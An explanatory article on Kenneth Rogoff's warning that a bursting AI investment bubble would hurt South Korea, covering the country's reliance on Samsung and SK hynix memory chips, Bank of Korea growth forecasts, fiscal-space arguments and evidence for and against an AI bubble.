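# Kenneth Rogoff's warning that an AI bubble burst would hit South Korea hard

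## What did Kenneth Rogoff say about Korea and AI?

On 12 November 2026, the American economist Kenneth Rogoff told a seminar at the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, that the artificial intelligence (AI) bubble will burst at some point and that this will be very painful for Korea. He also urged the Korean government not to let its spending rise with the boom. Korea earns a great deal from AI because two of its companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, are among the few makers of the memory chips that AI data centres need.

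Rogoff is a professor at Harvard University and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. He became known for research on eight centuries of financial crises, much of it with the economist Carmen Reinhart. Korean newspapers credit him with warning early of the 2008 crash, the European debt crisis and China's property slump. In the 2010s, when interest rates were near zero and many economists thought governments could safely borrow more, Rogoff argued for restraint, and critics called him an unrealistic advocate of austerity.

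Rogoff's headline-making remarks about Korea came in a panel discussion after a lecture on another subject. The lecture, "Debt supercycle versus secular stagnation", dealt with an old dispute among economists over whether the low interest rates after 2008 were a lasting condition or, as Rogoff holds, the long aftermath of debt crises. The Bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, proposed the lecture in person, according to the Financial News reporter 정 (2026), in *로고프 "부채 늘려 부양, 더 깊은 침체 불러..AI거품 꺼지면 한국은 큰 고통"*. The other panelists were Yoon Kyung-soo, who heads the Bank's research institute, Kim Jin-il, a member of the board that sets interest rates, Lee Jae-won of Seoul National University, and Lee Jae-woo, a former deputy director of the IMF's research department. Rogoff's remarks about Korea should carry weight because he has studied many crises, but they were a spoken judgement rather than a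 forecast built on Korean data.

### Chips, share prices and bubbles

A few big technology companies, known as hyperscalers, build and run most of the data centres that AI systems run in. The Korea Times' *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building* (2026) reported in September that American hyperscalers' spending on data centres was lifting Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. It also reported that investors at a conference in Seoul thought the boom was growing more fragile as financing became harder to get.

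Memory chips, which store the data a processor works on, link a data centre in Texas to a factory in Korea. The main type is DRAM, which a processor can read very quickly but which loses its contents when the power goes off. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and the American company Micron make most of the world's supply.

AI needs an unusual amount of memory, and that memory has to be fast. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which the processor has to fetch from memory repeatedly while it produces an answer. If they arrive slowly, a very expensive processor stands idle. The industry addresses this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack DRAM chips, wire them together vertically and mount the stack right next to the processor. One stack has a thousand or more data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. The leading AI processors each carry several stacks,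 so a hyperscaler that orders processors is in effect also ordering memory, much of it Korean.

The same two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, dominate the Korean stock market. In mid-2026, The Edge Singapore put their combined share of the KOSPI, the country's main index, at 56%. The index gives larger companies more weight, so even an investor who bought a fund tracking it to diversify had more than half the money in two chipmakers, though Samsung also makes phones and household appliances.

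People use the word "bubble" loosely. Here, an AI bubble means that prices and investment in AI depend on expected profits that are too large to be realised, which can happen even if the technology works. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. If they expect 100 a year and the company settles at 70, the price will fall, even if 70 is the best result in the company's history. Similarly, a chip factory planned for demand of 100 has too much capacity at 70, and the firms that would have supplied the next factory lose their orders.

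The Korean economist Kim Young-ik drew this distinction in July 2026, according to 许's *韩国“末日博士”：AI或许能改变世界，但阻止不了泡沫破裂*. Kim compared the Great Depression, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008, and found the same sequence in each: the innovation was real, optimism pushed prices too high, and borrowing made the rise steeper and the collapse worse. His current example was Samsung Electronics, whose shares dropped sharply after record quarterly results because investors had expected even more. These three crises were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms end well. But they do show that a useful technology does not prevent a crash, so someone can accept Rogoff's warning and still think highly of AI.

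### The warning

Rogoff was sure the AI bubble would burst. In *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks*, the Korea Herald's Im (2026) reports that he spoke of "a bursting of the AI bubble at some point" as a clear prospect. The Korean-language papers printed his remarks in translation, and one of them, Etoday, reported a stronger claim. In *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고*, 배 (2026) writes that Rogoff was 100% certain a huge collapse would come.

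He was just as plain that he did not know when the bubble would burst. The fullest Korean account, *AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울 것…언제일진 몰라* by the Herald Business reporter 김 (2026), adds a detail that Im's does not, that the burst might come only after prices had tripled again. It is unclear whether Rogoff meant the prices of shares, chips or AI assets in general, but the arithmetic is the same. If a price of 100 on the day of the seminar triples and then halves, it ends at 150, and anyone who sold at 100 because of Rogoff's warning would have missed a gain. The price would have to fall by two thirds from its peak to return to where it started. The warning is therefore close to useless as advice to investors, and a forecast with no date can hardly be proved wrong. It is more useful to a finance ministry, which has to decide how much permanent spending to base on income that may not last. For that decision,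 whether a bust is coming at all matters more than whether it comes in 2027 or 2030.

In English, Rogoff is quoted as saying that the burst "will be very painful in Korea". Im's opening sentence gives the newspaper's summary, that a burst "could hit South Korea particularly hard". "Could" is weaker than Rogoff's "will", and "particularly hard" compares Korea with other countries, which Rogoff does not do in the quotation.

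The comparison may still be a fair reading of what Rogoff meant. 정 reports that he called Korea the greatest beneficiary of the demand for AI chips and said in the same remark that it could suffer badly when the bubble bursts. It is natural to infer that the country gaining most from the boom would also lose most when it ends. 배 reported a different, explicit comparison, that the countries hit harder will be those that took in extra tax from rising profits and asset prices and raised their spending to match. On that account, chips make Korea vulnerable, and the government's spending choices can make it more so. Rogoff put no figure on the damage in any of these remarks.

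Rogoff thought a boom followed by a bust was better for a country than no boom at all, and his warning was about what Korea does with the money. He called the country "huge beneficiaries" of the AI boom, "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley", and said that it was "much better to be in that situation". The comparison fits the risk too, because people in a suburb live well on the city's wages but suffer when the city's main employer lays off staff, a decision in which they have no say.

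### What Rogoff wanted the government to do

Rogoff's advice was about the budget. "You are starting from a very favorable position", he told the Koreans, but that is "going to make the demands very big". He presumably meant demands for public spending, which are hard for a government to refuse when tax revenue is plentiful. According to 김, Rogoff said spending cannot go up every time conditions improve, because volatility, the size of the swings from good years to bad, will be very high.

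A made-up example shows why the swings matter. A government collects and spends 100 in a normal year. Its revenue rises to 130 in a boom, then falls to 95 in a bust. If it kept spending at 100 throughout, it enters the bust with a gap of 5 and savings of 30 from each boom year. If it raised spending to 130, it has a gap of 35 and no savings. It will also struggle to cut spending back to 100, because much of what governments add in good years, such as pensions, benefits and salaries, is very hard to take away in bad ones. 배 reported the same reasoning, that a government makes the eventual shock much larger if it keeps raising what it considers normal spending.

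The first government has kept what economists call fiscal space, the room to borrow and spend in a crisis without losing lenders' confidence. Fiscal space depends on how much the government already owes, what interest it pays, how fast the economy grows and how far lenders trust it to repay. That trust can change within days, and no statistical office can simply measure fiscal space. Rogoff told the panel that, according to a number of studies, countries with fairly low public debt cope better with this kind of shock. In *부채 늘려 경기 부양, 영원한 저금리 환상 속에서나 가능*, a later version of the Financial News report, 정 (2026) wrote that Rogoff regarded Korea's remaining room to take on debt as a crucial question, especially because a rapidly ageing population will probably push the debt up anyway.

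According to longer reports, Rogoff said that Korea should know how quickly it can afford to spend the money coming in, and should weigh the costs and benefits of each use. This is less severe than some of the headlines suggest. 서울신문's *AI 거품 언젠가 꺼져… 호황 믿고 재정지출 늘리면 안 돼* (2026) said that the government must not raise spending on the strength of the boom, and 이데일리's *로고프 "AI 거품 언젠가 터진다…한국, 재정 여력 지켜야"* (2026) said that Korea must preserve its fiscal space. Rogoff's advice allows Korea to spend some of the money, but not to treat the revenue of a very good year as normal.

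Besides the budget, the discussion covered wider use of Korea's currency, the won, and Elon Musk's idea that AI will bring such abundance that inflation stops mattering, which Rogoff rejected. They also discussed the division of wealth between old and young, and in 김's account Rogoff said that he did not know the figures for Korea and was speaking of countries in general. But EconoTimes' *Rogoff Warns South Korea’s AI Boom Could Deepen Fiscal Strains* (2026), a summary of the Korea Herald's story, presents the remark as a statement about older Koreans.

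Etoday reports that the other panellists also worried about credit, and that Lee Jae-woo pointed to the hyperscalers' enormous borrowing. The Bank of Korea, the host institution, has raised a similar concern. IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* describes the Bank's warning about vendor financing, in which a supplier such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, funds its own customers' purchases. The Bank thought this resembled the dot-com bubble of the 1990s, when sales funded by the sellers themselves made demand look stronger than it was.

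The National Assembly, which could act on Rogoff's advice about spending, was debating an 820.9 trillion won budget for 2027 and a proposed 162.3 trillion won Future Response Fund. EconoTimes reported that lawmakers disagreed over whether to invest the extra tax revenue from the chip boom or use it to reduce debt. Rogoff did not take a side on either bill in the remarks that Im and 김 reported. The reporter 정, not Rogoff, compared the warning with the government's spending plans up to 2030 and judged those plans too optimistic.

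## How much of Korea's economy depends on AI chips?

Chips brought in more than half of Korea's export earnings in November 2026, and the industry that includes them produced about a fifth of GDP in the first half of the year. Both shares had roughly doubled from a year earlier. Jobs and household spending depend much less on chips, so the bust Rogoff predicts would threaten Korea's income more directly than its employment.

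### Exports and profits

Korea exported goods worth 115.28 billion dollars in October 2026, 93.7% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) put November exports at 121.64 billion dollars, twice the figure for November 2025, and chip exports at 62.98 billion. The iNews24 reporter 박 (2026), in *반도체가 열어젖힌 韓 수출 1조달러 시대…11월도 '역대 최대'[종합]*, gives chips' share of the November total as 51.8%, up from 28.4% a year earlier. Memory chips alone made up 46.8%. Chips account for about three quarters of the increase in exports between November 2025 and November 2026.

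These figures leave out some of what Korea sells to data centres. The trade ministry lists solid-state drives, storage devices built from memory chips, under computers. Exports of these drives rose more than fivefold to 6.86 billion dollars, and adding them to chips brings the share to about 57%. Data centres also need transformers, cables, steel and cooling equipment, and 박 reports that exports rose 53% for electrical equipment and 22.8% for steel.

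Exports other than chips grew 35%, which would be excellent in an ordinary year. But computers and oil products accounted for more than half of that increase, and higher oil prices probably explain much of the rise in oil products. Car exports, long one of Korea's mainstays, fell 2.8%.

The profits are even more concentrated. Samsung Electronics made an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of 107.4 trillion won, about 80 billion dollars, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Its chip business earned 106.5 trillion of that, and phones, televisions and everything else it makes earned the other 0.9 trillion. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). That 80%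 margin is unusually high for a manufacturer. Together, the two companies made about 191 trillion won in three months.

Profits like these help explain why the two companies made up more than half of the KOSPI's value in mid-2026. On 22 June SK hynix overtook Samsung Electronics as the most valuable company in the index, the first change at the top in about 25 years, according to 김 (2026), in *SK하닉, 삼전 제치고 코스피 시총 1위…코스피 사상 최고치 [fn마감시황]*. An analyst quoted there said both companies profit from the same products, HBM and ordinary DRAM. In early December the KOSPI fell 5.01% in one day on worries about sales growth at a single American data-centre customer, OpenAI, according to 양 (2026), in *8000피에 산 삼전닉스에 물린 투자자…내년엔 본전 찾을까*.

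### From 7.5% to 20.7% of GDP

The best measure of Korea's dependence on chips is the industry's share of GDP. Export figures overstate the industry's place in the economy because they count the full price of a chip, including imported materials and parts. GDP counts only value added, which is the price minus what the chipmaker bought from other firms.

Korea's national accounts group chips with computers, electronics and optical equipment. This group averaged 7.5% of nominal GDP (GDP at current prices) from 2022 to 2025. Its share was 20.7% in the first half of 2026, according to the iNews24 reporter 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*.

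When the industry made up 7.5% of GDP, a 10% change in its output directly changed GDP by 0.75%. At its current share of 20.7%, the same change moves GDP by about 2.1%. In February the Bank of Korea forecast that the whole economy would grow by 2.0% in 2026, so a 10% fall in this industry's output would cancel out about a year of growth at that rate. This calculation leaves out any knock-on effects on suppliers, investment or consumers.

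Not all of the 20.7% depends on AI. The group includes phones and screens, and many memory chips go into laptops and cars. But the AI boom has also raised the price of ordinary memory. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) explains that manufacturers have moved production to HBM and similar products, which leaves less capacity for standard DRAM. If AI orders fell, manufacturers would presumably move capacity back, and the price of ordinary memory would fall too. The share that depends on AI is therefore probably larger than a list of the industry's products would suggest.

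Park Chang-hyun, who leads the Bank's forecasting team, told reporters that the share of information technology (IT) manufacturing had risen from 9% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026. The iNews24 reporter 홍 (2026), in *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑*, adds that most of the increase came from higher prices rather than larger quantities. In November a standard DRAM chip sold under contract for 51 dollars, 2.6 times the price a year earlier. The price of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, was 5.4 times as high.

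A rough calculation suggests that higher prices explain most of the rise in IT manufacturing's share of the economy from 9% to 20.7%. The Bank reported that nominal GDP grew 21.9% in the year to the first half of 2026, according to IntelliNews. Together, these figures imply that the industry grew to about 2.8 times its earlier size in money terms. If prices had not changed, and the industry had produced 25% more while the rest of the economy grew 2%, its share would have risen only to about 11%. With 40% more output, it would have reached 12%. On these assumptions, prices explain nine or ten of the nearly twelve percentage points.

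Value added also swings more than prices do, because input costs do not rise and fall with chip prices. Value added was 18.9% of the chip industry's output in 2023, a poor year, and 50.3% in 2024, according to *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락* (홍, 2026). If a batch of chips sells for 100 and contains inputs worth 81, its value added is 19. If the price rises 63% to 163 and the inputs still cost 81, value added more than quadruples to 82, about half of the price. If the price then falls 39%, back to 100, value added falls 77%.

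Higher chip prices benefit Korea by improving its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to that of its imports, so the same number of chips buys more oil and machinery. But a country can lose this gain much faster than it can lose factories or skills.

### How chip prices raised the growth forecasts

On 26 November 2026, two weeks after Rogoff's warning, the Bank of Korea forecast that real GDP, which leaves out price changes, would grow 3.9% in 2026, 4.1% in 2027 and 3.0% in 2028. It had raised its forecasts several times in a year:

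| Date of forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| February 2026 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| May 2026 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| August 2026 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 3.9% | 4.1% |

The Bank of Korea last raised its 2027 growth forecast by 1.2 percentage points, the largest upward revision since it began forecasting the following year's growth in 2008. The previous record was one point, in December 2009 (Kim, 2026, *Bank of Korea raises growth forecast for 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1%*, Korean government website).

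It may seem odd that dearer chips can raise a forecast of real growth. They do so through the weights. To calculate real growth, the Bank takes the growth in each industry's output at constant prices, multiplies it by the industry's share of nominal GDP in the previous year, and adds up the results:

real GDP growth this year = the sum, over all industries, of (share of nominal GDP last year × real growth this year)

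홍 gives the Bank's example, in which 10% growth in IT manufacturing adds one percentage point to GDP growth if the industry's share of GDP is 10%, and two points if its share is 20%. High chip prices in 2026 therefore more than double the industry's weight in the 2027 growth figure.

IT manufacturing's share of the economy has a large effect on total growth. Suppose IT manufacturing grows 10% and everything else grows 2%. The economy then grows 2.7% if IT manufacturing's share is 9%, as it was in 2025, and 3.6% if its share is 20%.

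The Bank denies that this is a statistical illusion. Lee Dong-ryeol, the head of its research department, argued that keeping the old weights would understate GDP. His accounting is right, because an extra chip adds more to output when chips are worth more. But this part of the upgrade does not mean that builders or restaurants are doing better. The higher weight also means that a decline in IT manufacturing lowers GDP growth more. If IT manufacturing shrank 10% while everything else grew 2%, the economy would grow 0.9% at the old share but shrink 0.4% at a share of 20%.

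The Bank upgraded its forecast partly because of the weights and partly because the economy had grown faster than it expected. The Korea Herald's *BOK revises up S. Korea's 2026 growth outlook to 3.9%* (2026) reported growth of 0.6% in the second quarter and 1.0% in the third, against forecasts of 0.2% and 0.3%. The new figure for 2027 is higher than the 3.5% in the Bank's optimistic scenario from August. The Bank may have underestimated the boom this often because it is cautious. It may also be unable to predict the chip market very well, in which case it could just as easily miss a fall.

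Other forecasters agree about 2026, which is almost over, but differ about 2027. The IMF expects growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 3.3% in 2027, while the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state-run think tank, expects 3.8% and 3.9%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecasts 3.7% for 2026. KDI raised its 2027 forecast even more than the Bank did, from 2.2% in August (The Korea Times, *KDI raises Korea's 2026 growth outlook to 3.2% amid AI boom*, 2026). The IMF's 2027 forecast is 0.8 percentage points below the Bank's, a wide gap for forecasts made only weeks apart.

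In January the Bank's governor at the time, Rhee Chang-yong, forecast growth of 1.8% in 2026, or 1.4% without the IT sector's contribution, according to The Korea Times' *Economic growth sans IT sector contribution projected at 1.4% in 2026* (2026). The boom has since made the overall forecast obsolete, but we can update the split roughly. In May the Bank thought that growth could pass 3% if the volume of chip exports rose by around 25%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If Semiconductor Export Volume Rises Over 20%, Growth Above 3% Possible*. If IT manufacturing as a whole grew by 25% in 2026, then at a weight of 9% it would contribute about 2.3 of the 3.9 points of growth forecast for the year, leaving 1.6 for the rest of the economy. If it grew by 20%, the rest would contribute 2.1. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the rest of the economy is doing slightly better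 than Rhee expected in January, and that chips account for most of the improvement in the forecast.

### Why the Bank of Korea expects the boom to last

Governor Shin told reporters there were "considerable grounds" for the forecast of 4.1% growth in 2027, citing chip companies' orders, sales and long-term contracts (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). The contracts are the firmest of these grounds. SK hynix has signed them with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. They usually run for five years, and prices follow the market within an agreed range (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*).

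The Bank's other main argument is that supply is short. In July it told a member of the National Assembly that demand had surged while makers were slow to expand production, and it dismissed fears that the cycle had peaked, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). A chip factory takes years to build, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Construction also adds to growth, and the Bank expects new factories, data centres and equipment for making HBM to raise investment in 2027.

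The Bank also thinks demand for memory has permanently grown. Park said that chips once went mainly into phones and personal computers but now also go into data centres, cars and robots. Park thought IT manufacturing would return to 9% of the economy only in a very extreme case, and expected a share in the mid-teens even if prices fell. Korea would still be much more exposed than before, because at a share of 15%, a 10% change in the industry's output moves GDP by 1.5%, twice as much as at the average share of 2022 to 2025.

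These are good reasons to expect a strong 2027. Customers who have signed for two years of chips cannot easily get out of their contracts, and nobody can build a rival factory in a few months. The case for strength after 2027 is weaker. The contracts leave up to half of SK hynix's capacity uncovered and still let prices fall within agreed ranges. The prediction of a shortage until 2030 comes from a company that benefits when customers believe it. Market prices in the autumn were mixed. Standard DRAM rose from 45 dollars in July to 51 in November, but NAND fell from 30.6 dollars to 28.2 in November alone.

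The Bank's analysis of the boom, published on the same day as the forecasts, found that the boom's main feature was its dependence on AI industry growth that had not yet happened, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*. AI companies order chips because they expect customers and revenue later. Full order books therefore reflect those companies' expectations, which Rogoff doubts, and are only weak evidence that the expectations are right.

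The Bank of Korea assumed that the volume of chip exports would grow more slowly over time, partly because American technology companies might slow their investment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea raises growth forecast for 2027 to 4.1%* (2026). Even in the Bank's pessimistic scenario, the economy grows 3.4% in 2027. The Bank and Rogoff could both be right, since the Bank's forecasts stop in 2028 and Rogoff gave no date for a burst.

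### Who has gained

Shin estimated that Korean chip companies would make operating profits of nearly 700 trillion won in 2026, more than a fifth of national income. Wages and profits each used to take roughly half of national income, but Shin estimated that in 2026 wages would take about 40% and profits about 60% (이, 2026, *신현송 "올해 명목 GDP 3000조 넘을 것"⋯반도체 영업이익 700조 육박*).

The Bank's researchers estimated that the chip boom would create 576 trillion won of value added in 2026 beyond what past trends would have produced. After wages, dividends and taxes, by their estimate, companies keep 57% of it (328 trillion won), the government gets 31% (about 179 trillion) and households get 7% (about 41 trillion), as 홍 (2026) reports in *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*.

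Households get so little because companies cannot raise pay and hire people as fast as chip prices rise. Households will also spend a smaller share of this money than they would of an ordinary pay rise. Much of it arrives as bonuses for IT workers, who pay higher rates of income tax than most people, and people save more of a one-off payment than of a permanent increase. SK hynix employees will each receive an estimated 570 million won (more than 420,000 dollars) in bonuses for their work in 2026, and Samsung's chip staff will each receive about 510 million won.

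Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up more than half of the stock market's value, but they employ well under 1% of Korea's workers. They had 165,000 staff in the first half of 2026, while Korea had the equivalent of about 26 million full-time workers in 2024. Their combined sales had grown 3.2 times since the first half of 2023, but their staff had grown only 6%, from 156,000 (홍, 2026, *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다*, citing another Bank of Korea study).

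Listed companies made 473.4 trillion won more in operating profit in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix accounted for 81% of the increase. The other companies together gained 89.3 trillion won, a substantial amount, but some of them also sell to data centres.

Korean suppliers gain less from chips than from Korea's older exports. Every 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added at other Korean firms, compared with an average of 34 won for the five main export industries. One reason is that chipmakers buy more of their inputs abroad. The Korean share fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. A billion won of AI-related exports also supports only about 1.5 jobs at suppliers, compared with 4.3 for cars and 3.8 for ships. A researcher at the Bank contrasted Korea, which is strong in memory, with Taiwan, which also designs,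 packages and tests chips and so keeps more of the work at home.

Little of the boom has reached ordinary people. Private consumption fell 0.2% in the third quarter of 2026, its first quarterly fall in nearly four years, even though the economy grew 1.0%. The Bank cut its forecast for consumption growth in 2026 from 2.1% to 1.8%, and Shin partly blamed falling share prices for the weakness. The Bank expects employment to rise by 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, which is modest given that economic growth is the fastest in five years.

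"That 700 trillion won will not disappear into a black hole," said Shin, the Bank's governor, who expects it to come back eventually as taxes, dividends and investment. The Bank expects the gains to spread noticeably from the first quarter of 2027, according to 이데일리's *한은 "반도체 호황 파급효과 내년 1분기부터 뚜렷해질 것"* (2026), and forecasts consumption growth of 2.4% for that year. Of the 328 trillion won that companies keep, the Bank's researchers expect them to invest only 19% in 2026 and hold the rest as cash and deposits.

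Companies are more likely to invest that cash in Korea if the boom continues. IT firms account for 46% of manufacturers' spending on equipment, so a chip slump would remove much of the investment that is supposed to spread the gains to everyone else. The other main channel is government spending, and the government's 179 trillion won is more than four times what households receive directly. If ministers spend it quickly, more Koreans will benefit from the boom but also depend on it.

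## Is AI investment a bubble, and can anyone date its end?

AI investment in late 2026 shows several of the usual signs of a bubble, above all spending that exceeds the companies' cash and growing debt to cover the gap. Demand for AI is also real and growing quickly, so these signs do not settle whether it is one. Nobody has found a reliable way to date the end of such a boom, and one of Rogoff's own past warnings was about eleven years early.

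### Spending ahead of the cash

Five hyperscalers, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October 2026, according to Bloomberg. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes more than $1 trillion of this to Alphabet, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and more than $800 billion to Meta. The total includes $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in orders for equipment, energy and other things.

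Much of this money will not be paid out soon, as some leases run for 30 years. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, such as spending on Meta's consumer gadgets and on content that Alphabet and Amazon license. But the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) notes in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* that the total leaves out the companies' existing leases and debts.

A hyperscaler that leases a data centre owes rent even if customers don't come, but such leases often let the tenant leave early, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. If the hyperscaler leaves early, the loss passes to the landlord and the landlord's lenders.

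Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds the cash its operations bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, operations brought in about 42 billion dollars and capital spending was 51.4 billion. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus 9.1 billion. *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026, iNews24) reports that this was the second negative quarter in a row. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised 12.4 billion dollars by selling shares and borrowed 28.7 billion by selling notes. Its long-term debt was almost six times as large as a year earlier. Meta's free cash flow is also negative. Oracle's turned negative first, and the company does not expect it to be positive again until 2028.

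Alphabet still made a net profit of 26.2 billion dollars in that quarter. Profit can stay high while cash runs out because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years the company uses it, but the company must pay builders and chipmakers now. Spending in 2026 will therefore reduce profits for years. Despite the profit, Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

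Borrowing has become expensive for some of these companies. The economist Dambisa Moyo notes in *The specter of AI-led slowdown* (2026) that Meta recently issued debt at 7.5% and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at 9.75%. To Moyo, these rates suggest that lenders want the returns shareholders usually expect. But the rates also reflect higher borrowing costs generally, since US government bond yields are close to their highest since 2002.

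A growing share of the money comes from private credit, loans made by investment funds rather than banks or the bond market. The BIS reports that funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These funds publish little about their loans, and the BIS warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

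The BIS shares the Bank of Korea's concern about suppliers that fund their own customers, which it calls circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 billion dollars in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports 10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid yet. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. Alphabet has some exposure of this kind because it owns part of Anthropic, an AI developer that also buys computing from Google. In the third quarter, Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX fell in value, which cut its earnings per share from 2.67 dollars to 2.12.

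Moyo cites a projection that the big technology companies will spend 650 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026. As a rough estimate, if the buildings and chips last six years on average and investors want a 10% return, AI would have to earn about 149 billion dollars a year from that one year of spending, after running costs, for six years. If the companies spend the same amount every year, the requirement builds up to almost 900 billion a year. For comparison, Alphabet's entire revenue is running at about 510 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending.

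### Why rivals may build too much

Managers can each make a reasonable decision and still overbuild together. The BIS suggests that the hyperscalers may be spending so much because they expect only a few companies to dominate AI. Each then has a reason to outspend the others, regardless of the effect on the industry as a whole.

Economists often describe such a race as a contest. In the simplest version, *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The amount that each firm does best to spend, given that the others do the same, is:

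spending per firm = V × (n − 1) / n²

With five firms and a prize of 100, each spends 16 and the industry spends 80. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 20 on average, so it expects a profit of 4. If all five spent 8 instead, their chances would be the same and each would expect a profit of 12. But if one firm cuts its spending to 8 while the others stay at 16, its chance drops to 11% and its expected profit to about 3, so no firm wants to cut first.

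The industry also has little protection if AI disappoints. If the five firms spend 80 and the prize turns out to be worth 50, they lose 30 between them.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, fits a much more detailed model of this kind to company accounts and published deals. It estimates that AI investment is around 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or around three times that level if demand responds less to lower prices. In the model, bigger booms end in deeper busts, partly because AI hardware is specialised and firms in trouble have to sell it cheaply. These results depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. Cloud computing, in which companies rent out computers over the internet, has supported at least three large providers for years. If AI also supports several large providers, the overbuilding is probably smaller.

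### What followed earlier booms

The BIS compares the AI boom with four others: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. Each began with a real breakthrough and attracted more capital than its profits could justify. In all four, investment eventually fell and the economy went into recession.

All four booms were followed by recessions, but they are famous partly because they ended badly, like the three crises that the Korean economist Kim Young-ik compared. The recessions also had other causes, such as bad harvests before the British crisis of 1847, and they differed greatly in depth. After the internet boom, the American economy shrank for only eight months. The comparison therefore supports Rogoff's claim that a bust is likely, but it doesn't show how bad the bust would be for Korea.

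Other BIS work is less pessimistic. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) concludes that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". It adds that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations, and that share prices have risen far above what the debt market implies. Lenders usually judge such prospects more soberly than shareholders, whose potential gains are unlimited, because lenders earn the same interest however well AI does and so think mainly about what could go wrong.

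### The case that demand is real

Customers are spending large and fast-growing sums on AI. Google's cloud business, which rents out AI computing and sells Google's own AI chips, had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its operating profit was $11.1 billion, so the growth did not come from selling at a loss. The head of the business described demand from AI developers, banks and other companies as "extraordinary", according to the Chinese research group 凤凰AI研究院 (2026), in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, faster than any earlier Google product.

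The technology is also improving quickly, which gives customers a reason to buy more. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Alphabet released a new Gemini model, Carbon, on the day of its October results, and its chief executive said the model beat the company's other recent one in almost every area. According to the BIS, studies of particular tasks such as coding and writing often find that AI saves workers 20% to 50% of their time. Estimated gains for whole economies are much smaller, at less than one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, because companies take time to reorganise their work.

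The spending could make sense even if success is far from certain. Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the investment forecast up to 2027 to estimate how large a boom would justify it. They find that the boom would have to raise the AI sector's productivity about 2.7 times. That is a lot to hope for, but investors only need to think it likely enough.

The buyers' willingness to pay is strong evidence that AI is useful, but weaker evidence that the revenue will last, because some of the buyers are AI developers, which pay for computing partly with investors' money. If that money runs out, Google will lose part of its cloud revenue.

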